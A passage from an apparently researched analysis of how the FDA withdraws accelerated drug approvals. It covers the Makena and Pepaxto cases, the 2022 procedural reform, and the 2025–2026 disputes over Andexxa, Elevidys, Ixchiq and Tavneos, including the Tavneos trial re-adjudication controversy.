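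Other studies did not settle the dispute in Covis's favor. In March 2021 an international group pooled 31 trials of progesterone and similar drugs. RAPS reported AMAG's announcement that the analysis "reaffirms" Makena's active ingredient for high-risk women carrying one baby. CDER focused on the five placebo-controlled trials that had tested this ingredient in such pregnancies, and found no benefit in women who had already had a preterm birth. It also reviewed three trials in women at high risk for other reasons, such as carrying twins, and five observational studies. None gave good support for the drug. Covis fairly objected that the three trials had not enrolled the women on Makena's label and that the observational studies had weaknesses, but the Meis trial's positive result increasingly looked like an exception.

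#### A smaller group of patients

As a compromise, Covis offered to narrow the label to women at the highest risk and study them in a new trial, while Makena stayed on sale for that group. It had found 87 women in PROLONG, about 5 percent of the total, who seemed to benefit by a new measure, the time from joining the trial to delivery, up to a limit of 35 weeks. It said that a similar group in the Meis trial had benefited too.

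CDER had several objections. Covis had chosen both the group and the measure after seeing the results, and if a trial is divided in enough ways, some small group will appear to benefit by chance. The new measure also counted a miscarriage or stillbirth the same way as a live birth. When CDER repeated one of Covis's analyses on comparable women in the Meis trial, it did not get the same result. In an earlier attempt to define a high-risk group, the company had selected trial sites partly by how often women on placebo there had delivered early, which tends to make any drug look better because it favors sites where the placebo group did badly.

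Covis itself called the analysis "hypothesis generating." Witten agreed, and therefore thought the analysis was a good reason to run a trial but not to keep a drug approved.

#### Unmet need and health equity

The company's most sympathetic argument was that withdrawal would leave women at risk with no approved treatment. Opponents of withdrawal had been making this point since 2020, when some warned that these women would have "absolutely no available therapeutic option" (RAPS, 2020). Preterm birth is also more common among Black women in the United States, and a speaker for the Preterm Birth Prevention Alliance told the hearing that evidence from American women of color should count for more than a trial of mostly white women in Europe.

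CDER did not dispute the need or the inequality, but replied that women at high risk deserved the same assurance as everyone else that an approved drug works. One committee member said, "Nobody needs a drug that doesn't work." Elise Erickson, a nurse-midwife and researcher, told the hearing that American obstetrics had a long history of experimenting on Black patients without their consent. She wanted researchers to study the drug openly in Black women who had a real choice to refuse, before anyone promoted it as a remedy for them.

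Supporters of the equity argument were right about who bore the burden of preterm birth, but they needed evidence that Makena reduced it. PROLONG included roughly 120 Black women, too few to rule out a modest benefit for this group. That uncertainty is a good reason for another study, but a weaker one for continuing to inject women with a drug that can cause blood clots, depression and allergic reactions. Some researchers had also reported more cancer in people whose mothers had taken the same ingredient during pregnancy, although CDER treated this only as a possible risk.

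#### Versions from other sources

Before 2011, women could get Makena's active ingredient from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order. Covis warned that women would turn to these pharmacies again if Makena were withdrawn. The pharmacies do not have to follow the same manufacturing standards as drug companies, so Covis thought withdrawal would replace a well-made product with riskier ones. Doctors could also prescribe generic copies of Delalutin, an older drug with the same ingredient and strength that the FDA had approved for other conditions.

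CDER answered that the law does not let it keep an ineffective drug approved in order to discourage people from getting the same drug elsewhere. It expected withdrawal to reduce demand for every version by showing doctors that the evidence had changed. Witten thought nobody could predict what would happen to compounding. She noted that use of the treatment had already dropped 45 percent, by Covis's figure, since PROLONG was published.

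#### A new trial while the drug stayed on sale

By 2022 both sides agreed that only another randomized, placebo-controlled trial could rescue Makena. Covis said women would be more willing to join if the drug stayed approved, and it had surveys to support this. In one, 78 percent of doctors and other providers said they were very or somewhat likely to recommend a placebo-controlled trial of an FDA-approved product to a pregnant patient.

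The survey was weak evidence. Its question did not say that the product was already approved for the condition under study, which would make a placebo unattractive. The patient survey did not ask women whether they would accept a chance of getting a placebo. PROLONG also supported CDER's position, because it had struggled to recruit American women once they could get Makena without joining. The patient representative on the committee said that if the drug were on the market, she would "find a way to get it" rather than join a trial. One member thought that withdrawal might put women off a trial, but most of those who addressed the point thought the opposite.

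Witten agreed with the majority but did not think the answer should decide the case, because the FDA should judge a drug by its benefits and risks, not by whether keeping it on sale would help its maker's research. She also noted that the trial Covis proposed would again measure early births, while a separate observational study would look at whether later births meant healthier babies. Even a good trial result would therefore not have supplied the evidence that Covis still had to provide.

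CDER also expected the new trial, which would need about 1,200 to 3,200 women, to take at least another ten years. By then, Makena would have been on the market for more than twenty years without confirmation of its benefit.

#### Midodrine and Iressa

Covis pointed out that the FDA had previously let midodrine and the lung cancer drug Iressa stay available after disappointing follow-up trials.

CDER replied that it judged each drug on its own merits. Its best argument was that none of the earlier drugs had failed to show an effect on the measure that had won them approval. Nobody doubted that midodrine raised blood pressure, for example, but it was unclear whether this helped patients enough. Makena had failed both to benefit newborns and to delay births.

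That difference made Makena's case weaker than the others, but it does not fully answer the charge of inconsistency. CDER warned that leaving Makena on the market for twenty years without proof would undermine accelerated approval, but by 2022 midodrine had already been on the market for twenty-six years.

Iressa's history also gave some support to Covis's hope that Makena might work for a particular group of patients. Iressa later left the American market, and in 2015 the FDA approved it again for lung cancer patients whose tumors carried particular mutations. But Covis wanted to keep selling Makena while it searched, and it had no biological marker like the one researchers had found to identify who would respond to Iressa.

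### Support and sales during the contest

Covis told the hearing that many medical organizations and groups representing minority patients supported keeping Makena. Professional societies still recommended the drug or advised doctors to consider it, which helped make it the standard treatment. CDER thought this argument was partly circular, since doctors used Makena because it was the only approved drug, and the company then cited that use as a reason to keep it approved.

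This support was weaker than midodrine's had been. Two leading professional bodies, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists and the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine, were missing from the hearing, and a headline in Pink Sheet's *Effectiveness Or Bust* called their absence "conspicuous." Unlike midodrine's defenders in 2010, Makena's defenders also had to explain away the results of a large, completed trial.

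Covis could keep selling and promoting Makena for its approved use until the final decision. Use fell by 45 percent, which shows that many doctors and patients did not wait for the FDA to act. But more than half of the earlier use continued three years after a trial that found no benefit was published.

In *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*, Craven (2023) quoted two outside critics of the delay. Joseph Ross, a professor at Yale, said the company should have moved to withdraw the drug immediately once the lack of benefit was clear. Daniel Aaron, a physician and lawyer at Harvard, thought the case showed how hard it was for the FDA to remove a drug against a company's wishes.

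### The refused wind-down

On March 7, 2023, the day after the deadline for final arguments, Covis announced that it would withdraw Makena voluntarily. It asked for an "orderly wind-down" of 21 weeks, about the length of the longest possible course. This would let women already receiving injections finish their course and let the company use up its remaining stock. Aaron suspected that the offer was "likely just an extension of sales."

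Commissioner Robert Califf and the new chief scientist, Namandjé Bumpus, refused the delay and withdrew the approval on April 6, effective immediately. The eight approved generic versions lost their approvals the same day. None of their makers had presented at the hearing. In the decision, which BioPharma Dive quoted, Califf and Bumpus wrote that there was "an insufficient demonstration of effectiveness to balance any level of risk." They acknowledged that preterm birth was a serious problem without a proven treatment, and said they hoped the decision would encourage research into one.

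The refusal was stricter than the 90 days allowed for phenformin, but patients who stopped phenformin needed another treatment. A woman who stopped Makena halfway through a pregnancy would lose nothing if the drug did not work. She might still feel abandoned, and Califf and Bumpus could not be certain that no woman benefited. But they had found that the evidence did not justify any risk, and they would have had trouble explaining why it justified another 21 weeks of risk.

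Makena's withdrawal was less abrupt in practice than on paper. Califf and Bumpus left it to CDER to decide how to carry it out. CDER could choose not to act against supplies that women needed to finish a course, and also had to decide what to do about compounded versions. Citeline's *Makena Enforcement Discretion, Compounding Still In Limbo Post Long-Awaited Withdrawal* reported that both questions were still open when the approval ended. The FDA had kept the Commissioner's office separate from CDER during the case, but ended that separation before the decision so that the two could plan the next steps, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*.

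From April 6, nobody could lawfully ship Makena or its generics across state lines. The FDA acknowledged in its announcement that some of the drug had already reached the people who would supply or inject it, and advised patients with questions to talk to their healthcare provider. Three days later, Covis (2023) said it was carrying out the withdrawal under CDER's guidance.

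## Pepaxto, 2021–2024: the first use of a faster procedure

In December 2022, while the Makena case was still running, Congress rewrote the procedure for withdrawing an accelerated approval. The FDA first used the new version on Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The case took 231 days from proposal to withdrawal, compared with 913 for Makena. But Pepaxto was an easier drug to remove, so the reform doesn't account for the whole difference.

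### What Congress changed

The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which became law on December 29, 2022, dropped the informal hearing that the U.S. Code (2013) had required. The U.S. Code now lists the new steps in *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*.

| | Before the Act | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Opening step | Notice of opportunity for a hearing | Notice with an explanation of the reasons |
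| Company's chance to speak | Public hearing | Meeting with the Commissioner or a deputy chosen for the case |
| Company's written case | Evidence filed before the hearing | Written appeal |
| Advisory committee | Present at the hearing | Only if the company asks and no committee has already advised on the withdrawal |
| Public comment | No separate step in the statute | Required, with a published response from the FDA |
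| FDA's deadline for a decision | None | None |

The change to the advisory committee's role probably matters most. Makena went before a committee in 2019 and again in 2022, and the FDA took fourteen months to prepare the second meeting. Now the FDA can consult a committee before it proposes withdrawal, and the company has no right to a second meeting.

Companies also gained a safeguard. If someone other than the Commissioner decides the appeal, that person must have taken no part in the proposal to withdraw approval and must not work under anyone who did, except the Commissioner. The old rule had let CDER staff advise on a case that CDER had brought.

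Congress set no deadlines for the FDA to propose a withdrawal, arrange the meeting or decide the appeal.

The Act was also meant to prevent the recruitment problem that had slowed Makena's second trial. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, or within a set time afterward. By the date of approval, it must specify conditions for the trial, which can include enrollment targets and a completion date. A company's failure to meet them is a ground for withdrawal. Conti (2024), in *FDA's new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process*, reports that the FDA's cancer center cited the new power over confirmatory trials in March 2024 when it declined to approve two applications from the drug company Regeneron.

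### OCEAN: a bad result ten weeks after approval

Pepaxto (melphalan flufenamide) breaks down in the body into melphalan, an older chemotherapy drug. The FDA approved it on February 26, 2021, for use with the steroid dexamethasone. The approval covered myeloma patients who had already had at least four treatments and whose cancer had resisted all three main classes of drug for the disease. No available treatment cures myeloma, so patients typically relapse and need another drug.

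The evidence for approval was thin. In a trial called HORIZON, Pepaxto reduced signs of the disease in 23.7 percent of 97 such patients, for a median of 4.2 months, and none had a complete response. HORIZON had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the drug helped patients live longer.

The drug's maker, a small Swedish company called Oncopeptides, was already running the confirmatory trial. OCEAN randomly assigned 495 patients to Pepaxto or to pomalidomide, another myeloma drug, each with dexamethasone. Oncopeptides sent the FDA the main results on May 7, 2021, ten weeks after the approval. The FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto* (2024) gives these figures:

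| Outcome | Pepaxto | Pomalidomide | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time without progression | 6.9 months | 4.9 months | 0.82 (0.66 to 1.01) |
| Median survival, data to February 2021 | 19.7 months | 25.0 months | 1.10 (0.85 to 1.44) |
| Share who had died, data to February 2022 | 65.9% | 59.0% | 1.14 (0.91 to 1.42) |

The trial mainly tested whether Pepaxto delayed progression, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064). Patients on Pepaxto also seemed to die sooner, but that difference was not significant either, and the later data were compatible with anything from a 9 percent lower death rate to a 42 percent higher one. OCEAN therefore did not prove that Pepaxto shortened lives. But the company had to show that the drug was safe and effective, and a possible two-month delay in progression could not make up for a possible loss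 of five months of life.

CDER suspected that the extra deaths occurred because Pepaxto left some patients too weak to tolerate their next treatment. Melphalan damages the bone marrow, which makes blood cells, and 90 percent of patients on Pepaxto had severe side effects, compared with 74 percent on pomalidomide. The difference in deaths was largest more than 60 days after the last dose.

OCEAN was an imperfect test of the approved use because its patients had received two to four earlier treatments, while the label required at least four. Cancer companies often run confirmatory trials in patients at an earlier stage, partly because those patients are easier to recruit once the drug is on sale. OCEAN therefore left some doubt about the drug's effect in the sickest patients, but HORIZON could not resolve it in the drug's favor.

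### The company leaves and comes back

In July 2021 the FDA partly halted clinical trials of Pepaxto and warned the public about the deaths. It planned an advisory committee meeting for October 28. On October 22, Oncopeptides stopped selling the drug in the United States at the FDA's request and asked the agency to withdraw the approval. CDER canceled the meeting.

Oncopeptides took back its request on January 13, 2022, before the FDA had completed the withdrawal. The company still did not sell the drug, but it kept the approval, and CDER had to start again. The committee met on September 22, 2022, almost eleven months later than planned, and voted 14 to 2 that Pepaxto's benefits did not outweigh its risks for the patients it was approved to treat.

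Oncopeptides based its defense partly on a reanalysis of OCEAN. After the results were in, it reassessed 29 patients on pomalidomide and counted them as having progressed, which the trial's original plan would not have done. This made the main result narrowly significant (p = 0.032). When the FDA rechecked the cases and applied its usual rules, the result was no longer significant (p = 0.084). The choice of rules hardly changed the size of the benefit, which was never more than about two months.

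### From proposal to withdrawal

CDER proposed withdrawal on July 7, 2023, on the grounds that OCEAN had failed to confirm a benefit and that Pepaxto was not shown to be safe or effective. Because the committee had already met, Oncopeptides could not ask for another meeting. It filed its appeal on August 4. Five days later Peter Marks, head of the FDA's center for biological products, wrote to both sides as the official chosen to decide the case.

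Marks gave CDER a month to answer the appeal and held a two-hour video meeting with both sides on October 2. He withdrew the approval on February 23, 2024, effective immediately.

Oncopeptides argued that pomalidomide, not Pepaxto, had distorted the survival figures. It said such drugs can lengthen survival in some patients without a matching effect on progression, and that the effect depends on age. Marks found little support for this in studies of myeloma. In any case, OCEAN had measured survival directly, so nobody needed to infer it from progression.

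The company's fallback was a narrower label for patients who seemed to do better, including those who had never had a stem cell transplant. Marks asked for the figures on these patients by age. Among those aged 75 or over, the 33 on Pepaxto had lived about four months longer than the 37 on pomalidomide. But the pomalidomide patients had been sicker from the start:

| Patients aged 75 or over without a transplant | Pepaxto | Pomalidomide |
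|---|---|---|
| Median number of earlier treatments | 2 | 3 |
| High-risk genetic changes in the cancer | 27% | 46% |
| Reduced kidney function | 41% | 65% |

Marks thought this imbalance also cast doubt on the results for younger patients without a transplant. That inference was weaker, because a chance imbalance in one group does not show that there was one in another. Still, Oncopeptides had chosen its groups after seeing the results, so it would have needed a new trial to confirm the benefit in either group.

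The company also pointed out that Pepaxto was still approved in Europe. The European label excluded patients whose cancer had returned within three years of a transplant, a restriction similar to the one Oncopeptides wanted. Marks replied that he had to apply American law to the evidence before him, and that the company could separately seek approval for a narrower use. He also noted that patients had alternatives, including treatments made from their own immune cells.

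### Did the reform make withdrawal faster?

The Pepaxto case took 231 days, only about four months less than the Avastin case, which took eleven months under the old procedure, including a two-day hearing. The Makena case took thirty months, partly because of how the FDA handled the old procedure.

Gaffney (2024), in *Accelerated Removal*, gives the dates on which the failed trials became known, which allow a fuller comparison of Pepaxto with Makena, in days:

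| Stage | Makena | Pepaxto |
|---|---|---|
| Trial result to proposed withdrawal | 577 | 791 |
| Proposal to hearing or meeting | 742 | 87 |
| Hearing or meeting to withdrawal | 171 | 144 |
| Total | 1,490 | 1,022 |

After the proposal to withdraw it, Pepaxto's case moved faster than Makena's, and nearly all the time was saved before the two sides met. The Act partly explains this, because it replaced a public hearing and a second committee with a short meeting. But after the arguments ended, Marks took almost as long to decide as the FDA had taken from the start of Makena's hearing to the drug's withdrawal.

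Before the proposal, Pepaxto's case was slower. Oncopeptides' change of mind caused much of the delay, but CDER also waited more than nine months after the committee's vote to propose withdrawal. It may have been waiting for the new law for part of that time, but the law was in force for the last six months. The Act does not limit how long this stage can take. Removing Pepaxto took two years and nine months from the trial result.

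Gaffney gives several reasons why Pepaxto would probably have been withdrawn faster than Makena under any procedure. Officials handling Makena were also dealing with the Covid-19 pandemic. Pepaxto's approval was recent, so the FDA's reviewers still knew the drug well, and they could cite a possible survival problem. Makena's owners fought withdrawal throughout and had public support, while the proposal to withdraw Pepaxto drew only four comments. Three favored keeping the drug on the market, including one from the International Myeloma Foundation.

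Pepaxto had also been off the American market for 21 months when CDER proposed withdrawal. Its maker had no American sales to protect by delaying the case, and patients did not face losing a drug they were taking. The new procedure still lets a company sell its drug until the final decision, as Makena's owners did, so we can learn little from Pepaxto about how the procedure would work against a company with a large income at stake.

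Even in this easier case, the FDA had to consult a committee, write a detailed proposal, answer an appeal, invite public comment, meet the company and review further submissions. The halt in sales in October 2021 did the most for public health. It came five and a half months after the trial result and did not depend on the new law.

### Guidance and later use

The Act required the FDA to publish draft guidance on the new procedure by June 2024, and the agency published it that December. In the draft, the FDA said CDER should generally consult an advisory committee before proposing withdrawal. It expected 30 days to be enough for a company to appeal and for the public to comment. It also said that a company should base its appeal on evidence it had already shown the committee, unless it had a good reason for not presenting new evidence earlier. This should make it harder for a company to prolong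 a case with new analyses of an old trial.

The draft also said that, except in "unusual circumstances," the FDA would withdraw an approval once it found that a trial had not confirmed the benefit or that the drug was not shown to be safe and effective. But the FDA did not set itself a deadline for deciding an appeal, and the guidance would not be binding. In February 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations still described a hearing with an advisory committee for biological products, three years after Congress had dropped that requirement.

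By December 2024 the FDA had used the new procedure only once, according to the National Law Review. The procedure may have a greater effect on companies that never contest a withdrawal, because a company that expects to lose in seven months instead of thirty has less to gain by fighting. Troutman's *Accelerated Approval Process Is Not Without Risk* (2024) counted 41 withdrawals among 315 accelerated approvals, and only the makers of Avastin, Makena and Pepaxto had contested withdrawal through to a final decision. But companies often gave up approvals before the reform too, so these figures cannot show whether it has changed their behavior.

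Gaffney thinks the requirement to start confirmatory trials earlier may do more than the new withdrawal steps, and Pepaxto gives some support to this view. OCEAN was already running when Pepaxto was approved, so the FDA had the result within ten weeks of approval, whereas the results of Makena's second trial came eight years after that drug's approval.

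## Andexxa, Elevidys and Tavneos, 2025–2026: when the FDA asks a company to stop selling

When the FDA concludes that a product should leave the market, it usually begins by asking the company to stop selling it. The request has no legal force, so a company can refuse and keep selling. The FDA must then drop the matter or use its formal powers. Companies often agree anyway, because they expect to lose a formal case or because a public dispute would frighten off doctors and investors. Many are also waiting for the FDA's decisions on other products.

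The FDA pressed three companies to stop selling a drug between July 2025 and January 2026. AstraZeneca stopped selling Andexxa. Sarepta at first refused to stop selling Elevidys, then agreed three days later and resumed sales within a week. Amgen refused and kept selling Tavneos.

### Andexxa: an exit for commercial reasons

Andexxa stops the effect of two common blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban, in patients with life-threatening bleeding. The thinners block factor Xa, a protein that helps blood clot. Andexxa is an altered copy of factor Xa, and the thinners bind to it instead. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in May 2018 because it sharply reduced the thinners' activity in healthy volunteers. The maker still had to show that it helped people who were bleeding.

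The confirmatory trial, ANNEXA-I, randomly assigned 530 patients with bleeding inside the skull to Andexxa or usual care, which for most patients meant a cheaper concentrate of clotting factors. Andexxa controlled the bleeding in 67 percent of patients and usual care in 53 percent, so the investigators stopped the trial early. But 27 of the 263 patients on Andexxa (10.3 percent) had a dangerous clot within 30 days, compared with 15 of 267 (5.6 percent) on usual care. The difference was largest for strokes caused by clots, with 17 on Andexxa and 4 on usual care.

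For every 100 patients treated, Andexxa controlled about 14 more bleeds and caused about five more clots. The trial found no clear difference in deaths or disability after a month. An improvement in either might have justified the extra clots.

The FDA took these results to an advisory committee on November 21, 2024. AstraZeneca, which had acquired the drug by buying an earlier owner, wanted full approval. It later gave up and ended American sales on December 22, 2025, citing commercial reasons. The FDA announced that it no longer considered the drug's benefits greater than its risks, and that it had received reports of serious and fatal clots.

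Both explanations may be true. Hospitals had a cheaper alternative, and AstraZeneca would have struggled to sell a drug with these trial results even if the FDA had let it stay on the market. Outsiders cannot tell how much the FDA's view influenced the company's decision. The FDA avoided a contested withdrawal, but hospitals could still buy Andexxa for more than a year after the committee met. Throughout that time, the FDA could have opened a case under the faster procedure that Congress created in 2022, but it did not.

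### Elevidys: refusal, pause and return

Sarepta Therapeutics had far more to lose, because Elevidys, its gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, brought in nearly half of its product revenue in 2024. A single infusion cost $3.2 million. Duchenne destroys the muscles of boys who cannot make the protein dystrophin. Most of them stop walking by their early teens and die young. Elevidys uses a virus to carry a shortened gene for the protein into muscle cells.

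The evidence that Elevidys helped was disputed from the start. The FDA gave the treatment accelerated approval in June 2023, for boys of four and five who could walk, because treated boys made the shortened protein. A placebo-controlled trial missed its main goal that October. In June 2024 Peter Marks, the official who had just decided the Pepaxto case, nevertheless overruled his own reviewers and extended the approval to nearly all patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk.

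In March 2025 Sarepta announced that a 16-year-old boy had died of liver failure after treatment with Elevidys. After a 15-year-old boy died the same way, the company stopped supplying the drug in June to patients who, like both boys, could not walk. Doctors set the dose by body weight, so older and heavier patients receive more of the virus that carries the gene. In July the public learned that a 51-year-old man had also died of liver failure, in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy that used the same type of virus. Sarepta had already told the FDA about his death but had not announced it.

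On July 18, FDA officials met Sarepta and asked it to stop all shipments. The company refused, saying it had seen no new danger in patients who could walk, the only ones it was still supplying. The FDA published both the request and the refusal that day, and put several of the company's other gene therapy trials on hold. Sarepta's shares lost more than a third of their value.

On July 21 Sarepta agreed to pause shipments from the following evening. It said it needed a productive relationship with the FDA, which was still reviewing a new warning for the label. Sarepta had the most revenue at stake of the three companies, and it gave in within three days. Refusing would have protected its sales only as long as the FDA chose not to act, and its other treatments depended on the same officials.

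Families were divided about the risk, but many wanted the treatment back. Boys do not regain the muscle they lose while waiting, so parents saw a pause as a harm in itself. Conservative commentators attacked Vinay Prasad, who had replaced Marks as head of the FDA's center for biological products. The best known of these commentators was Laura Loomer, an activist with access to President Trump.

The FDA was meanwhile investigating the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil who could walk and had received Elevidys. If the treatment had killed him, Sarepta's main argument would have failed. On July 28 the agency said the death was unrelated to the treatment and recommended that Sarepta resume supply to patients who could walk. Prasad left the FDA the next day and returned less than two weeks later.

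The FDA was under a lot of political pressure, and the timing of its reversal suggests that this played a part. But the agency also had a defensible medical reason, since both boys whose deaths it linked to Elevidys had been unable to walk. It could not easily defend having asked for a complete stop ten days earlier on much the same evidence.

On November 14, 2025, the FDA made a lasting change to Elevidys's label. The new label removed patients who cannot walk from the approved use and added a boxed warning, the most serious kind, about liver failure. The FDA also required Sarepta to study liver injury in about 200 more patients. This was close to what the company had been doing voluntarily since June.

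### Ixchiq: the power behind the request

Sarepta also had to consider that the FDA could suspend its license. Companies sell biological products, such as Elevidys and vaccines, under licenses rather than drug approvals, and a different law governs how the government stops those sales.

The FDA used that law on August 22, 2025, against Ixchiq, a vaccine for chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe joint pain. The French company Valneva had won accelerated approval for Ixchiq in November 2023, based on the antibodies the vaccine produced. Ixchiq contains a weakened live virus, and some people who received it developed an illness much like chikungunya. In May 2025 American health officials recommended a pause in its use for people aged 60 and over. The FDA lifted the pause on August 6 and narrowed the label. Sixteen days later, after new reports of serious illness, it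 suspended the license, and Valneva had to stop shipping the vaccine in the United States immediately.

The FDA attributed one death from brain inflammation to Ixchiq. It also said nobody had yet confirmed that the vaccine prevented disease. Chikungunya is rare in the United States and travelers could get another vaccine, so even a small risk was hard to justify for most Americans. European regulators, who had lifted their own age restriction in July, read the evidence differently and kept Ixchiq available.

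The differences between the two kinds of product are as follows:

| | Ordinary drug | Biological product |
|---|---|---|
| Who can suspend sales before a hearing | The health secretary in person | The FDA |
| Finding required | An imminent hazard to public health | Reasonable grounds for revocation and a danger to health |
| Mandatory recall | No general power | Available for a serious hazard |

One ground for revoking a biological license is that the product is not safe and effective for its intended uses. To suspend the license, the FDA needs only reasonable grounds to believe this, and it can prove its case afterward.

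The distinction between biologics and chemical drugs goes back to 1901, when a batch of diphtheria antitoxin made from the blood of a horse with tetanus killed 13 children in St. Louis. In 1902 Congress required licenses for such products, which the government could suspend or revoke. Medicines made from living things vary from batch to batch, so officials needed to be able to stop a manufacturer quickly. Chemical drugs came under a separate law, and Congress did not add a suspension power to it until 1962. Much of the reason for the distinction no longer applies, since a pill can injure the liver as badly as a gene therapy can.

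Suspension also removes a company's incentive to delay, since it earns nothing from the product until the case ends. This gives it a stronger reason to settle or leave the market than it would have in an ordinary withdrawal, when it can keep selling. Valneva gave up its US license in January 2026, five months after the suspension, and there was no hearing on whether the FDA or European regulators had judged the vaccine correctly.

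### Tavneos: nine patients out of 331

Tavneos (avacopan) is an ordinary drug, taken as a capsule. It treats severe ANCA-associated vasculitis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks small blood vessels, often destroying the kidneys or lungs. Doctors treat the disease with immune-suppressing drugs and steroids such as prednisone. Long-term steroid use can cause diabetes, brittle bones and serious infections, so patients have good reason to want to take less.

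A small company, ChemoCentryx, developed Tavneos and won approval on October 7, 2021. The approval relied on one trial, ADVOCATE, which randomly assigned 331 patients to Tavneos or to gradually reduced doses of prednisone. All patients also took standard immune-suppressing drugs. Amgen bought ChemoCentryx for $3.7 billion a year after the approval.

A patient counted as in remission if they had no signs of active disease and had taken no steroids for vasculitis in the previous four weeks. A committee judged this without knowing which drug each patient had taken. The FDA had told ChemoCentryx in 2016 that Tavneos had to be better than prednisone, not just as good, at keeping patients in remission through week 52.

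CDER published its account of what happened next in the Federal Register (2026) on April 30. On November 5, 2019, the contractor running the trial locked the database, treating the data as final, and revealed which patients had taken Tavneos. The first analysis gave a p-value of 0.1025. If Tavneos had been no better than prednisone, a difference at least as large as the one observed would have appeared by chance about one time in ten. The trial had failed because its plan required a p-value below 0.05.

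ChemoCentryx's chief medical officer asked his colleagues to check the figures, writing, "We cannot afford to miss a superiority outcome here." They found no errors. He and the head of biostatistics then searched the unblinded data for patients who had no active disease but whom the committee had marked as not in remission, often because they had taken steroids.

They picked nine cases, six on Tavneos and three on prednisone. Before sending the cases back, they had a statistician calculate that the result would become significant if five of the Tavneos patients changed to sustained remission. The committee's chairman then judged the nine cases again, without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and changed exactly five on Tavneos. None of the three prednisone patients could have affected the week-52 result, because two had left the trial early and the third had taken too many steroids.

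ChemoCentryx locked the database again on November 20. The new p-value was 0.0132, and the advantage for Tavneos was 12.5 percentage points. Five patients are about 3 percent of those on Tavneos, so the original advantage was probably near 9 points.

The company did not tell the FDA about the first analysis. When reviewers asked in December 2020 when it had unblinded the data, the company gave only the date of the second database lock. The reviewers opposed approval even without this information, and an 18-member advisory committee was split. The reviewers' superiors approved Tavneos partly because they trusted the trial's safeguards and wanted another option for a rare disease.

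The FDA learned of the first analysis from a lawsuit. Shareholders had sued ChemoCentryx for fraud, and in May 2025 their expert described the re-judging in a report to the court. The court dismissed the suit in August without addressing that allegation. A week later, in reply to CDER's questions, Amgen confirmed the main facts but maintained that the changes had been proper.

### Amgen refuses

On January 16, 2026, the FDA asked Amgen to take Tavneos off the market. Amgen refused on January 28, according to BioSpace's *Amgen Will Not Heed FDA Request To Withdraw Rare Disease Drug Tavneos*. The company's head of research said the request was a surprise, although Amgen had confirmed the key facts to the FDA five months earlier.

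The FDA then increased the pressure by warning the public on March 31 about 76 cases of liver injury in patients taking Tavneos, 54 of which led to hospital treatment and eight to death. Seven patients had vanishing bile duct syndrome, in which the small ducts that drain the liver disappear, and three of them died (BioSpace, *Amgen shores up Tavneos' FDA defense with Duke data analysis*, 2026). The FDA had known in 2021 that Tavneos could harm the liver, but not that it could cause this syndrome. Amgen's Japanese partner, Kissei, also reported 20 deaths among patients since 2022, without establishing that Tavneos had caused them. Kissei advised doctors not to start new patients on the drug but soon withdrew that advice (BioSpace, *Amgen deploys patients to defend troubled Tavneos in FDA hearing request*).

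CDER formally proposed withdrawing approval of Tavneos on April 27, arguing that the drug lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness and that its application contained untrue statements of material fact. The FDA's *CDER proposes to withdraw approval of TAVNEOS* (2026) advised doctors to discuss alternatives with their patients while the drug stayed on sale.

Amgen requested a hearing on June 1, the last day allowed. The FDA's notice gave the company until June 29 to submit its evidence, but BioSpace later reported the deadline as July 29, which suggests that the agency allowed an extra month. Amgen filed on July 23.

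In June, between those dates, Amgen lost important support when the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted its 2021 article on ADVOCATE. Two of the article's authors had requested the retraction, saying they had not known about the nine cases. Fierce Pharma's *Amgen hands in data package in hopes of FDA hearing* quotes the journal as calling the re-judging "inconsistent with proper research conduct."

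### The case for keeping Tavneos

Amgen argues in a 104-page filing that ChemoCentryx's re-judging fixed a small number of errors and changed no clinical data, according to UA.News' *FDA proposes withdrawing Tavneos approval in the US* (2026), which summarizes a report by Ars Technica. Amgen also conceded that it would have handled the matter differently and that ChemoCentryx had not told the FDA.

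This argument has some merit. The trial's rules on steroids were inconsistent, as CDER acknowledges, and could be read as allowing a patient who took steroids for something like an allergy to count as in remission. One of the nine cases involved a plain data-entry error. If the committee had misapplied the rules, the first result was also wrong.

But ChemoCentryx searched only for patients wrongly marked as not in remission, not for those wrongly marked as in remission, and it knew which changes would make the trial succeed. Even if a blinded chairman judged each case honestly, the result would still be biased, because someone who had seen the trial's results chose the cases.

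To deal with this objection, Amgen paid the Duke Clinical Research Institute to judge the trial's main outcomes again, with nobody knowing who had taken which drug. Amgen (2026) published the results in July:

| Outcome | Tavneos | Prednisone | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remission at week 26 | 68.1% | 67.1% | 2.2 points (−7.5 to 11.9) |
| Sustained remission at week 52 | 61.4% | 52.4% | 9.8 points (−0.3 to 19.9) |

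Tavneos did about as well as prednisone at week 26 and probably somewhat better at week 52, though the interval for the week 52 difference just includes zero. Amgen acknowledges that the new analysis did not show superiority. The new estimate is close to what the trial's result probably was before ChemoCentryx reopened the nine cases.

CDER had said in April that no new analysis could save the trial. Each extra analysis makes a positive result by chance more likely, and by 2026 everyone knew what the earlier ones had found. That is a strong reason to distrust a favorable re-analysis, but it matters less here because this one came out worse for Tavneos than the result the FDA had relied on.

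Amgen also argues that patients on Tavneos did at least as well as the others with a median of 81 percent less steroid exposure. For someone who already has diabetes or brittle bones from years of prednisone, controlling the disease equally well with much less of the drug could be a real benefit. But Tavneos was meant to replace prednisone, so the lower exposure follows largely from the trial's design. And because everyone also took powerful immune-suppressing drugs, similar remission rates might mean that Tavneos worked as well as prednisone, or that neither added much. Showing that Tavneos was superior, as the FDA demanded, would have settled this question.

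Amgen also cites 71 studies of ordinary medical practice, in which 93 percent of patients were in remission after a year. That pooled figure has no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of Tavneos from that of the drugs patients took with it. A study that compared patients with and without Tavneos found 19 percent fewer relapses with Tavneos, but the confidence interval ran from 41 percent fewer to 13 percent more.

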